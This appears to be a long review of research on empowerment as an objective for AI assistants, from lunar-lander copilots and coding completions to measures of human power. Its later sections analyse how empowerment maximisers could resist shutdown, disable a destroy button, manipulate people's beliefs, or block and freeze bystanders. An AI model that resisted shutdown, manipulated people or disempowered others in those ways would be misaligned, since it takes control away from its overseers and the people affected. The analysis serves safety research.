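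*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. If the robot wrongly infers that the goal is behind door B, it opens only B, whereas a robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. If the person can also stay put, opening B alone gives two possible outcomes, or 1 bit of empowerment, while opening B and C gives three, or 1.58 bits. Opening the other two doors adds nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

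The second robot avoids the mistake only because it can open both doors. If it had time for just one, the person would have 1 bit of empowerment whichever door it opened, so maximising empowerment would give the robot no reason to prefer C. A robot that guessed the goal correctly 80% of the time would then be more useful than one that chose between B and C at random.

### A replacement for Asimov's laws

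Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws in strict order. A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, it must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed three quantities with similar aims:

| Aim | Quantity to keep high |
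|---|---|
| Protect the human | The human's empowerment |
| Respond to the human | The capacity from the human's actions to the robot's later states |
| Preserve the robot | The robot's own empowerment |

A robot that maintains a person's empowerment has a reason to keep them safe, even if it doesn't understand the word "harm", because an injured person can usually do less than a healthy one, and a dead person has zero empowerment under the convention from the first section. The robot also has a reason not to lock them indoors for their own protection. The second quantity is zero if the robot ignores the person, and rises as the person's actions make more difference to what the robot does.

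Asimov ranked his laws, but Salge and Polani's summary lists the three aims without ranking them. A designer could rank the quantities or add them up with weights. Suppose a robot with 4 bits of empowerment can prevent a person from losing 1 bit, but will be destroyed in the process. If the person's bits and the robot's count equally, the robot should save itself. It should sacrifice itself only if each of the person's bits counts more than four times as much as its own. A strict ranking with the human first avoids this calculation, but it would require the robot to destroy itself even to prevent the person from losing a hundredth of a bit.

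The paper demonstrated the idea in proof-of-principle scenarios. Du and colleagues believe their work, three years later, was the first to successfully use the idea behind empowerment to assist real people.

### Freeing a trapped person

AvE stands for Assistance via Empowerment. The assistant learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward in two parts:

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers anything that does not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is the weight given to that estimate.

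In the first test, blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner or at the centre of a grid. The person headed straight for a goal cell but could not move the blocks. The assistant could move them but could not see the goal. It estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states, each of which included the positions of both the person and the blocks. It assumed only that the person could step into any free neighbouring cell. A version that needed less computation used the variance of the end states instead of the count.

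Du and colleagues ran 100 trials for each starting position and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person in the corner | Person at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
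| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers it from all possible cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Maximises the variance of end states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

When the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and faster. Without such a list, it failed in up to half the trials because the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The simulated person then stood beside the block and waited, so the assistant got no further evidence about the goal. An assistant maximising empowerment would have moved the block away, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

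The step counts make goal inference look better than it was because they exclude the failures, in which the person was still waiting after 1,000 steps. But the failures lasted that long only because the simulated person couldn't object. A real person could have pointed at the block or told the assistant to move it.

### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues ran the test with real people in the video game Lunar Lander, in which a player fires three thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find the game very hard. A copilot received the player's commands and could replace them with its own. It had no information about where the flags were, but it kept a record of the player's last 20 actions.

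Both versions of the copilot earned a reward for landing in the right place, so their training included a goal. One version also earned a small bonus for empowerment, calculated by simulating ten random continuations from each state and measuring the variance of the craft's final positions. The player and the copilot controlled the same craft, so the bonus measured their joint control and not the player's alone.

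Du and colleagues first tried the copilots with simulated pilots. One pilot, which took a wrong action 30% of the time, landed successfully in 8.5% of games with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the one that received the bonus. Another tended to repeat its previous action, and the bonus made almost no difference to its success rate (38.4% and 37.3%).

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The order varied between players to separate the copilot's effect from the effect of practice. Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the other, which slowed and steadied the craft although nobody had programmed it to.

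It is less clear whether the players felt more in control. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the statement that they had sufficient control 4.7 on average with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Some players said that the extra stability came with less control over the side thrusters.

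The weight on empowerment also had to be small. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A landed craft can't move anywhere else, so a copilot that gives most weight to keeping options open has a reason not to land.

### Giving another agent more choices

AvE needs a simulator in which the assistant can try out what the person might do. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching. They called the agent it helps the leader, and defined three measures of the leader's choice:

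1. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
2. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the state after n steps, given the leader's policy and the helper's actions.
3. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Taking the helper's actions as given stops the helper from earning reward by varying its own behaviour. In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and the later state under the leader's own policy. In a noisy world, it also counts outcomes the leader does not control, such as the roll of a die.

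Immediate choice is the easiest to calculate, but it measures something different from control. A leader that is equally likely to move in any of four directions has 2 bits of immediate choice. If it moves north 97% of the time and in each other direction 1% of the time, it has 0.24 bits, even though the same four moves are available. Because Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader usually chooses the actions it values most, the measure is high when several actions look about equally good to the leader and low when it knows exactly where it wants to go.

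They first tested the helper in two small grids where the leader wanted an apple. In one, the leader could reach the apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In the other, the apple lay in a dead end that the leader could reach alone. With a long horizon and enough weight on later steps, the helper operated the switch in the first grid and stayed out of the way in the second. With a short horizon, it could block the entrance to the dead end, because the leader would have fewer choices inside.

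Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran AvE in these grids with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only at 3 steps and left the dead end clear only at 1 step, so none of the three worked in both. They suspect AvE's estimate mixed the helper's empowerment with the leader's.

In a larger test, two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The researchers trained a pair to do this, froze one as the leader, and trained a new helper to maximise the leader's immediate choice. The helper received no reward for apples, but the leader collected about as many as it did with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. A leader waiting beside an apple for its partner has little choice about what to do next, whereas one with a cooperative partner can go to any of several apples.

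Three helpers in a game of tag also learned to shield a leader from its pursuers. They did better than helpers that received the leader's reward, perhaps because immediate choice gave them feedback at every step, whereas the reward changed only when a pursuer caught the leader. In both tests, the researchers calculated immediate choice from the leader's policy, so the helpers did not have to estimate it from observation. Every leader was an artificial agent with a fixed policy. Such an agent shows its preferences much more consistently than a person does, and cannot react to a helper that gets in its way.

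### Learning which human actions matter

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses effective empowerment, the control a person actually exercises. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), measures this control as the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a random later time. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this measure over the states they pass through, so it can accept a loss of the person's control now to give them more later.

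ESR estimates this information from two learned scores, as Song and colleagues' EELMA later did for language-model agents. The networks learn by looking at a batch of later states and picking out the one that really followed. The difference between the score that uses the person's action and the score that does not estimates

log₂ [P(later state | situation, person's action) / P(later state | situation)]

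If stepping left makes the person four times as likely to be in the left-hand room later, and they do end up there, the assistant's reward is 2 bits. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to bring about situations where this reward is high.

The method requires no simulator and no model of the person's goals, but the assistant must see the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside the person. The paper's theorem about average reward assumes that the possible goals are evenly spread and that people pursue their goals sensibly, though the method itself does not make the second assumption.

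The researchers extended Du and colleagues' block-moving test from two blocks to five, seven and ten. With two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually did equally well, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. An ESR assistant that considered only the person's immediate empowerment did far worse than one that planned ahead.

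They also used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and pass each other ingredients and dishes. The "human" was a network that had learned to play by imitation. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
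| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the best score in every kitchen, beating a random assistant by 21% to 40%. However, the other trained assistants were weak baselines, since neither clearly beat the random one in any kitchen. The results therefore support ESR as a way to estimate empowerment more strongly than they support the claim that empowering someone is better than inferring what they want.

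Maximising a person's influence differs from maximising what they produce. In one episode of these experiments, which used only simulated humans, the ESR assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was already nearly full. Filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner, but following the human's lead made the human's choice of pot matter more.

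### Where a coding assistant should stop

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while someone is typing. A long suggestion can begin well and then commit the programmer to a design they did not want. Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop before the next real decision, rather than interrupt the programmer with frequent questions about what they intend.

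Their method, Empower, starts from finished programs. It cuts each program at a random point, then asks a language model how probable each following piece of text was. It keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ (probability of the whole continuation) < η

The threshold η is a number of bits. The assistant trains on this continuation followed by a signal to stop. Suppose a programmer has typed "for i" and the language model gives these probabilities to what came next:

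| Next piece | Probability | Probability of everything so far | Bits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| range | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| (n) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| : | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| if | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.94 |

With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the assistant learns to complete the line and stop before "if", so the programmer decides what the loop should do.

The connection with empowerment is indirect. The programmer's effective empowerment is the information that their next piece of text gives about the later text. This cannot exceed the uncertainty about that piece, so writing something predictable gives the programmer little influence. Ellis and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from a single example, the text that actually followed. They do not measure whether the programmer has more control afterwards, and their training data contain no interaction between a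 programmer and an assistant.

Unpredictable text can be unimportant, so the reverse inference also fails. A variable's name may be hard to guess and appear many times in the rest of the file, so knowing it makes the later text much easier to predict, but the program runs the same way whatever the name is. As in the control room full of lamps, the result depends on which differences count.

Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. A language model wrote these solutions, which stood in for human text. For the first test, another language model acted as the programmer on 554 new problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens, the short pieces into which language models divide text. The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests, with the best competing version of each assistant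 for comparison.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower was compared with the same models without extra training, and with versions trained to write continuations of fixed or random length. It scored higher in all six comparisons, although one gap was only two percentage points, about the standard error of each score. Short suggestions alone did not explain the gains. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the Llama assistant without extra training had 54% of its suggestions accepted when limited to ten tokens, against 32% for Empower, but the programmer solved far fewer problems with that assistant than with Empower. Ellis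 and colleagues give no score for the simulated programmers working alone, so the table shows which assistant was best but not how much any of them helped.

Eighteen people took part in the user study. Each spent 25 minutes on one of two Python problems without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the model without that training, with suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

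| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would prefer to use it | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions, but it made fewer, so each person accepted about 17, compared with 21 from the untrained model. They may have preferred Empower only because it interrupted less often and more briefly. Comparing it with an assistant whose suggestions were equally short and infrequent would have tested this. The paper also does not report whether participants solved the problem more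 often or sooner with Empower, though this would be hard to judge after 25 minutes of practice on the same problem.

The assistant that people used was also much less cautious than the one in the simulation. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues set its threshold at 4 bits instead of 0.32. A choice between two equally likely continuations uses 1 bit, so this assistant could learn to write past three such choices before stopping. In the "for" loop above, it would have continued beyond "if". The study supports giving programmers fewer and shorter suggestions, but it did not test an assistant that leaves every real decision to them.

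### Later proposals

These methods all measure how much a person's actions affect outcomes, but not whether the effects are the ones the person intended. The lamp with swapped buttons in the first section still gave one bit of empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* argues that if a measure stays the same when the outcomes belonging to different goals are swapped, an assistant that maximises it has no reason to preserve the connection the person relies on. A wheelchair with left and right steering swapped would score as well as a normal one.

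Two other proposals put goals back into the measure without guessing which one a person has. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) both measure people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, allowing for their limited rationality. They also combine the power of several people. The earlier assistants served one person or leader at a time, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found that this can reduce a bystander's control.

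*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses "empowerment" in a different sense. It examines whether real conversations with AI assistants distort what someone believes, pressure them into a value judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, an assistant might convince someone that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland. That person can still do everything they could do before, so their potential empowerment is unchanged, but they may now clear a forest they would have wanted to protect.

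## Where maximising empowerment does harm

A machine that maximises empowerment can cause harm as well as overlook it. The kind of harm depends on whether the machine maximises its own empowerment, its user's, or the combined empowerment of several people.

### The agent's own empowerment

The argument that an empowerment maximiser would resist shutdown has five premises:

1. The agent's reward is its own empowerment, added up over future steps.
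2. After a shutdown, nothing the agent does has any effect, so its empowerment is zero from then on.
3. The agent's model of the world includes shutdown, and the agent looks far enough ahead to see it coming.
4. The agent can do something that makes shutdown less likely.
5. Doing so loses the agent less empowerment than the shutdown would.

An agent that maximises empowerment can have reason to disable its off switch without fearing death or being hostile towards the operator. Suppose it has 3 bits of empowerment at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the operator switches it off permanently. Its expected discounted total is 151 bits. If the switch were disabled, the total would be 300. The agent would gain by disabling the switch even if this took 34 steps and left it with no empowerment until it finished.

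The premise about the agent's model is the easiest to deny. Cannell (2022) points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that the formula for channel capacity treats the agent as a box outside the world that can always send any sequence of actions. An agent that thought of itself this way would not understand that pulling out a cable stops its actions from having any effect. It would also count billions of dollars in cryptocurrency as its own, because some sequence of keystrokes would transfer them. Cannell expects capable agents to overcome both errors by learning that they are physical things with limited computing power. A designer could try to keep an agent ignorant of its off switch, but it would then also fail to notice when it was about to unplug itself by accident.

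The same reward can set an agent against people who want to control the same things. This argument has three premises:

1. The outcomes that count towards the agent's empowerment include things that people also use.
2. For some of these things, more control for the agent means less for people.
3. The agent can take that control without losing more elsewhere, for example through retaliation.

Suppose a lamp has two switches, either of which toggles it. A person has one switch and presses it at random half the time. The agent has the other and must act without knowing whether the person will press theirs. The lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the agent does, so the agent's empowerment over it is zero. If the agent cuts the wire to the person's switch, its empowerment rises to one bit. The person loses all control of the lamp, though they had full control as long as the agent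 left its own switch alone.

An agent can also gain control through people who do what it asks. Cannell notes that an agent living among others exerts much of its influence through them, which makes social status worth having. A maximiser will persuade people or override them, depending on which gives it more control, because it isn't rewarded for consent itself.

An agent with more control may also be less responsive. Under Abel and colleagues' limit on combining empowerment with plasticity, also reported in Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), an agent with nearly maximum control would have little capacity left to react to instructions. The limit implies no such conflict for agents far below that maximum.

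One reply is to give the agent a short horizon. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent in the first example expects 5.94 bits with the switch working and 6 with it disabled, so it would not give up even one step of control to disable the switch. But if the operator is already reaching for the switch and the agent can block the way without giving up any control, complying leaves the agent with 3 bits and blocking leaves it with 6. A short horizon therefore discourages planning against shutdown more than it discourages last-moment resistance. It also removes much of the foresight that made empowerment attractive, the kind that leads an agent to fetch a key long before it reaches the door.

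A designer can instead restrict which outcomes count, as Ji and colleagues did when they defined empowerment over the positions of three cubes. This removes the direct reward for controlling anything else, but the agent still has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot move the cubes while it is off. It may also have indirect reasons to control other things, because Ji and colleagues restricted only which changes earn reward. The agent still sees everything and can use any of it to move the cubes.

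Giving empowerment a low weight beside other rewards works better, up to a point. If each bit counts for 0.001 units of reward, disabling the switch is worth 0.15 units to the first agent, and an expected penalty of 0.2 would deter it. If the agent then becomes able to choose among a million times as many outcomes, its empowerment rises from 3 bits to 23, disabling the switch is worth 1.14 units, and the penalty no longer deters it. The logarithm keeps this growth slow, but the designer still has to set the weight for the most capable version of the agent. The other rewards can also give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, since a machine that is off cannot finish its task.

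The evidence for the shutdown argument is still indirect. Agents that maximise empowerment have dodged zombies in Crafter and dammed streams of lava, but no one tried to switch the agent off in either experiment.

### The user's empowerment

For Cannell, an agent that maximises only its own empowerment is the purest form of dangerous AI, one that neither loves nor hates people and simply does not care about them. He proposes to keep the rest of the design and change whose empowerment counts. If instrumental convergence holds for people's goals too, an AI that helps them gain knowledge, wealth and health would not need a detailed model of what they value. In the discussion below the essay, he expresses the claim as a formula:

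plan that maximises Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ plan that maximises Σ βᵗ V(wₜ), as β approaches 1

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V measures how good that state is by the person's own values, P measures the person's power in it, and β is a discount factor. Cannell claims this holds for a wide class of values if the person cares enough about the distant future.

The known theorems are weaker. Turner and colleagues' result, for example, is about how many reshuffled reward functions favour a state with more options, and it has exceptions. Two plans can also agree almost all the time and differ at the moment that matters. Suppose $100 grows by 5% a year for someone who has 40 years to live and benefits from the money only by spending it. To get the most benefit, they would save for 39 years and then spend about $670. An assistant that maximises their options gives the same advice for 39 years,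 but in the last year it still has no reason to recommend spending, so they may die without using the money.

One reader, building on a comment by Charlie Steiner, objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources without spending them, and would want them to want this too. Cannell replied that much spending only converts one kind of option into another, as when money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence. He conceded that an expensive meal eaten alone at home does reduce empowerment. His solution is to learn people's short-term values directly and rely on empowerment for the long term, which is why the title includes "almost". He expects the short-term part to be much easier to learn. Even so, the AI would need a model of what people want to do with their options, and the proposal was attractive because it seemed not to need one.

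People who want to commit themselves are a harder case. Another commenter mentioned tourists who board a deep-sea submarine and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Both choose to have fewer options for a while. The commenter also cited Du and colleagues' lunar lander, where the copilot hovered instead of landing when empowerment had too much weight. Cannell answered that the game was too short to test his claim. A craft with limited fuel will crash if it keeps hovering, while a pilot who lands safely can live for years, so a longer horizon favours landing.

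A longer horizon works for the lander because landing leads to more options later. It gives an empowerment maximiser no reason to help the protesters, who give up options for the tree. The commenter added that the right horizon is hard to set. If it is too short, the assistant refuses to land, and if it is too long, the assistant never lets anyone spend their money.

A commenter called JenniferRM asked what an AI maximising her empowerment would do if she decided to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell said that if the AI maximised only her empowerment, it would never want her to give up. He argued that any well-aligned system would prevent suicide, because suicidal thoughts come from suffering and nearly everyone would prefer to end the suffering and live. JenniferRM replied that the problem extends to smaller sacrifices. An AI that prefers maximum empowerment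 objects whenever someone chooses less, and a person who has to overpower it or negotiate with it is no longer in charge.

Long lists of options can also leave a person worse off because they choose badly. Heitzig and Potham take this into account by measuring a person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over the goals g that the person might have. C(g) is the discounted probability that they attain g if they behave as people are likely to, including making mistakes. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so one option that always works counts for more than two that each work half the time. Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power, the same as their empowerment.

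Now suppose that each item on a menu meets a different goal and that the person is e^β times as likely to pick the item they want as any one of the others. The values below use β = 3 and ζ = 2, without discounting.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.32 bits | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 0.53 | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 0.17 | 6.64 bits | 1.51 bits |
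| 1,000 | 0.02 | 9.97 bits | −1.36 bits |

An empowerment maximiser would keep adding items. Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 here. That is still a lot of items, since the person would pick the wrong one almost half the time. With ζ = 4, the robot would offer six items and the person would succeed 80% of the time. ζ therefore largely determines how many mistakes the robot will accept for the sake of variety.

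An assistant may also be able to raise the score by influencing the person's behaviour. This is particularly easy with effective empowerment, because it depends on how much that behaviour varies. Someone who could have tea, coffee or juice but drinks tea every morning has zero effective empowerment over their breakfast. If the assistant hides the tea and leaves them equally likely to choose coffee or juice, their effective empowerment rises to one bit, but their potential empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1 and they can no longer have the drink they wanted.

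Potential empowerment does not rule out manipulation either. One of Cannell's critics imagined an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday or brainwashing that person into pursuing power more effectively for the rest of their life. Both increase the person's later empowerment, and the critic could not see why the first would score higher under the formula. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would achieve more by producing the wealth itself.

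But Cannell also predicts that the AI would eventually want to change some aspects of people's minds, which he thinks would probably be in their long-term interest. He finds it plausible that the AI would want people to upload their minds to computers and have fewer biological descendants. These predictions would reassure only someone who already equates people's interests with their empowerment, which is the point in dispute.

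A model of human behaviour creates further opportunities for manipulation. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make them coordinate badly. For example, it might tell each of two neighbours that the other has already agreed to help repair a shared well. They suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe others will do and what the robot predicts. They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which training gives the robot a convenient but inaccurate picture of people. For example, if the robot wrongly predicted that people could handle a thousand options, it would offer that many and record a high score.

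### The bystander's empowerment

An assistant can serve its user well and still reduce someone else's control. Yang and colleagues call this bystander disempowerment. They take the bystander's effective empowerment over the next few steps, E_B, at every state the episode passes through, and add up the values with a discount:

J_B(π) = average of Σ γᵗ E_B(Sₜ) when the assistant follows policy π

D_B = J_B(reference policy) − J_B(trained policy)

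The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive. D_B has to be a comparison because a bystander in a cramped corner may have little control whatever the assistant does. It can also detect losses that a count of reachable places would miss. For example, if someone else decides where the bystander goes, the bystander may still visit every room, but their own actions no longer determine which room they enter.

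Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Suppose closing a certain door increases the user's present and future empowerment but takes 0.4 bits from the bystander. If the trained assistant closes it five more times than the reference assistant would, after discounting, the bystander loses at least 2 bits. If everything else the trained assistant does gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander is worse off overall. In general, disempowerment follows if

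ηδ > ε

where δ is the least the bystander loses each time the assistant makes such a trade-off, η is the discounted number of extra times it does so, and ε is the most the bystander can gain from all other differences between the two policies. The theorem is close to bookkeeping, because ε has to cover every other effect of the assistant. It identifies the behaviour to look for, but it does not say how often assistants will learn that behaviour.

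The researchers generated 400 random layouts on 5 by 5 grids, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. Each layout contained walls, boxes, a simulated user and a simulated bystander. The user and bystander planned routes to their own goal cells, and whenever one of them arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The layout generator put boxes next to the user's starting cell, so the assistant usually had something to clear away.

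One version of each assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other learned to help the user reach their current goal. Yang and colleagues call the second objective goal inference. According to the paper's appendix, though, this assistant could see the goal, so wrong guesses should not explain its results. Neither version received any reward related to the bystander. The reference assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

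| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. More capable assistants were sometimes less harmful. Among the empowerment maximisers, the rate fell significantly when the assistant could move any box instead of only those beside it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this gave it more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

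The percentages show how often bystanders lost control, but not how much they lost. The baseline also changes from row to row, because the reference assistant chooses at random among whatever actions are available. In the last row these include freezing the bystander, which makes the reference easier to beat. The researchers' estimate of empowerment is narrower than their definition. It measures how well a person's first move predicts their position three steps later if everyone else moves at random. It therefore misses losses that take longer to appear, and it assumes that a trained assistant that is deliberately blocking the way will stop doing so.

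Yang and colleagues also examined the layouts with the most severe disempowerment. An assistant that could only push boxes shoved them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal cell for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. The assistant did this when maximising empowerment but not under goal inference, which gave it a more definite task. An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow passage and stood inside it until the user came that way, though not in every training run.

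In a layout for the assistant without a body, a box trapped the bystander in a corner. The assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Goal inference did more harm than maximising empowerment in this layout, since an assistant that tries to increase the user's options has some reason to open up the corner too. An assistant with the power to freeze people used it whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby.

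The researchers offer an explanation for the 96% rate. A goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user, and freezing the bystander removes it. The empowerment maximiser assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's options, so it has already allowed for the disturbance. The paper does not test this explanation, and expecting random movement does not always remove the incentive to interfere. The agent on the landing expected the person to press their switch at random, yet it gained one bit by cutting the wire.

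The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. In a further test, the researchers tried this in 110 layouts where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher rate than in the main experiment. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest.

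Across the 106 layouts, the user collected significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is a good trade-off. They gave both people equal weight, and the measure does not determine whether the assistant's owner should count for more. A joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

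### Power shared among several people

Adding up empowerment has another weakness, because the sum is the same whether two people have 3 bits each or one has 6 and the other none. Heitzig and Potham replace the sum with

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is each person's power and ξ, which is greater than zero, sets how strongly the measure favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people's power combines as follows.

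| First person | Second person | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 6 bits | 0.91 bits |
| 6 bits | 0 bits | 6 bits | −0.02 bits |
| 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits | −0.001 bits |

If one of two people has no power, P cannot rise above zero, however much power the other gains. If both start with 1 bit, P is already zero, so nothing the robot does for one of them can make up for taking away the other's last choice between two options. Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea of minimal individual rights. When people have many options, the measure allows more trade-offs between them. Taking one option from a person can be worthwhile if it gives two to somebody equally powerful, or five to somebody with twice as many options.

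The protection of a person's last choice weakens as the number of people grows. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that it holds against gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each. With ξ = 1, that means one other person, so if three people have 1 bit each, the robot can increase P by taking one person's last bit and raising the other two to 3 bits. Protecting someone against the combined gains of a million people would require a ξ of about 20, and the robot would then give almost all its attention to whoever had the least power.

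The full objective also covers time and uncertainty:

L = −log₂ of the average of (Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ

Pₜ is the group's power at time t. A larger η makes the robot avoid periods of low power even if later periods are better, and a larger ρ makes it avoid gambles. The robot prefers actions that lead to higher L but does not always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule because their measure probably leaves out some aspects of power, and fully maximising it might sacrifice them.

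Because the objective depends on how people behave, the robot sometimes has a reason to check an instruction. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, makes mistakes just as often when confirming, and discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the robot obeys immediately, the discounted chance that the person gets what they wanted is 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, but asking for two gives only 0.958, so the robot asks once and then obeys. The objective also favours binding promises about how the robot will respond to commands, because people can plan better if they know what it will do.

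A robot with this objective may sometimes prevent its own shutdown. *A Fair Objective* analyses a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. Having both buttons gives the person more choice, but using either one leaves them with less power because the robot stops helping. Destroying the robot makes that loss permanent. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to use either button too often or considers its own help too valuable.

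Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power as L measures it. That defence is weakest when people want to stop the robot because they think its measure or its model of them is wrong, since the robot would use the same faulty calculation to decide whether to let them stop it.

So far, the only experiment has been small. Heitzig and Potham put a robot and one simulated person in a grid world where a locked door separated the person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, so an agent can learn a useful sequence of actions from this reward. The experiment could not test the aversion to inequality because it included only one person, and that person had no button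 to press. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale estimation and testing to a companion paper.

### What carries over to an agent that seeks its own empowerment

For an agent that maximises its own empowerment, everyone else is a bystander. Yang and colleagues' theorem also applies if the agent takes the user's place, because the proof adds up only the bystander's gains and losses. The assistants in their experiments needed no hostility to block and freeze; they did so because their reward gave no value to the bystander's control. A reward for the agent's own empowerment likewise gives no value to anyone else's control for its own sake.

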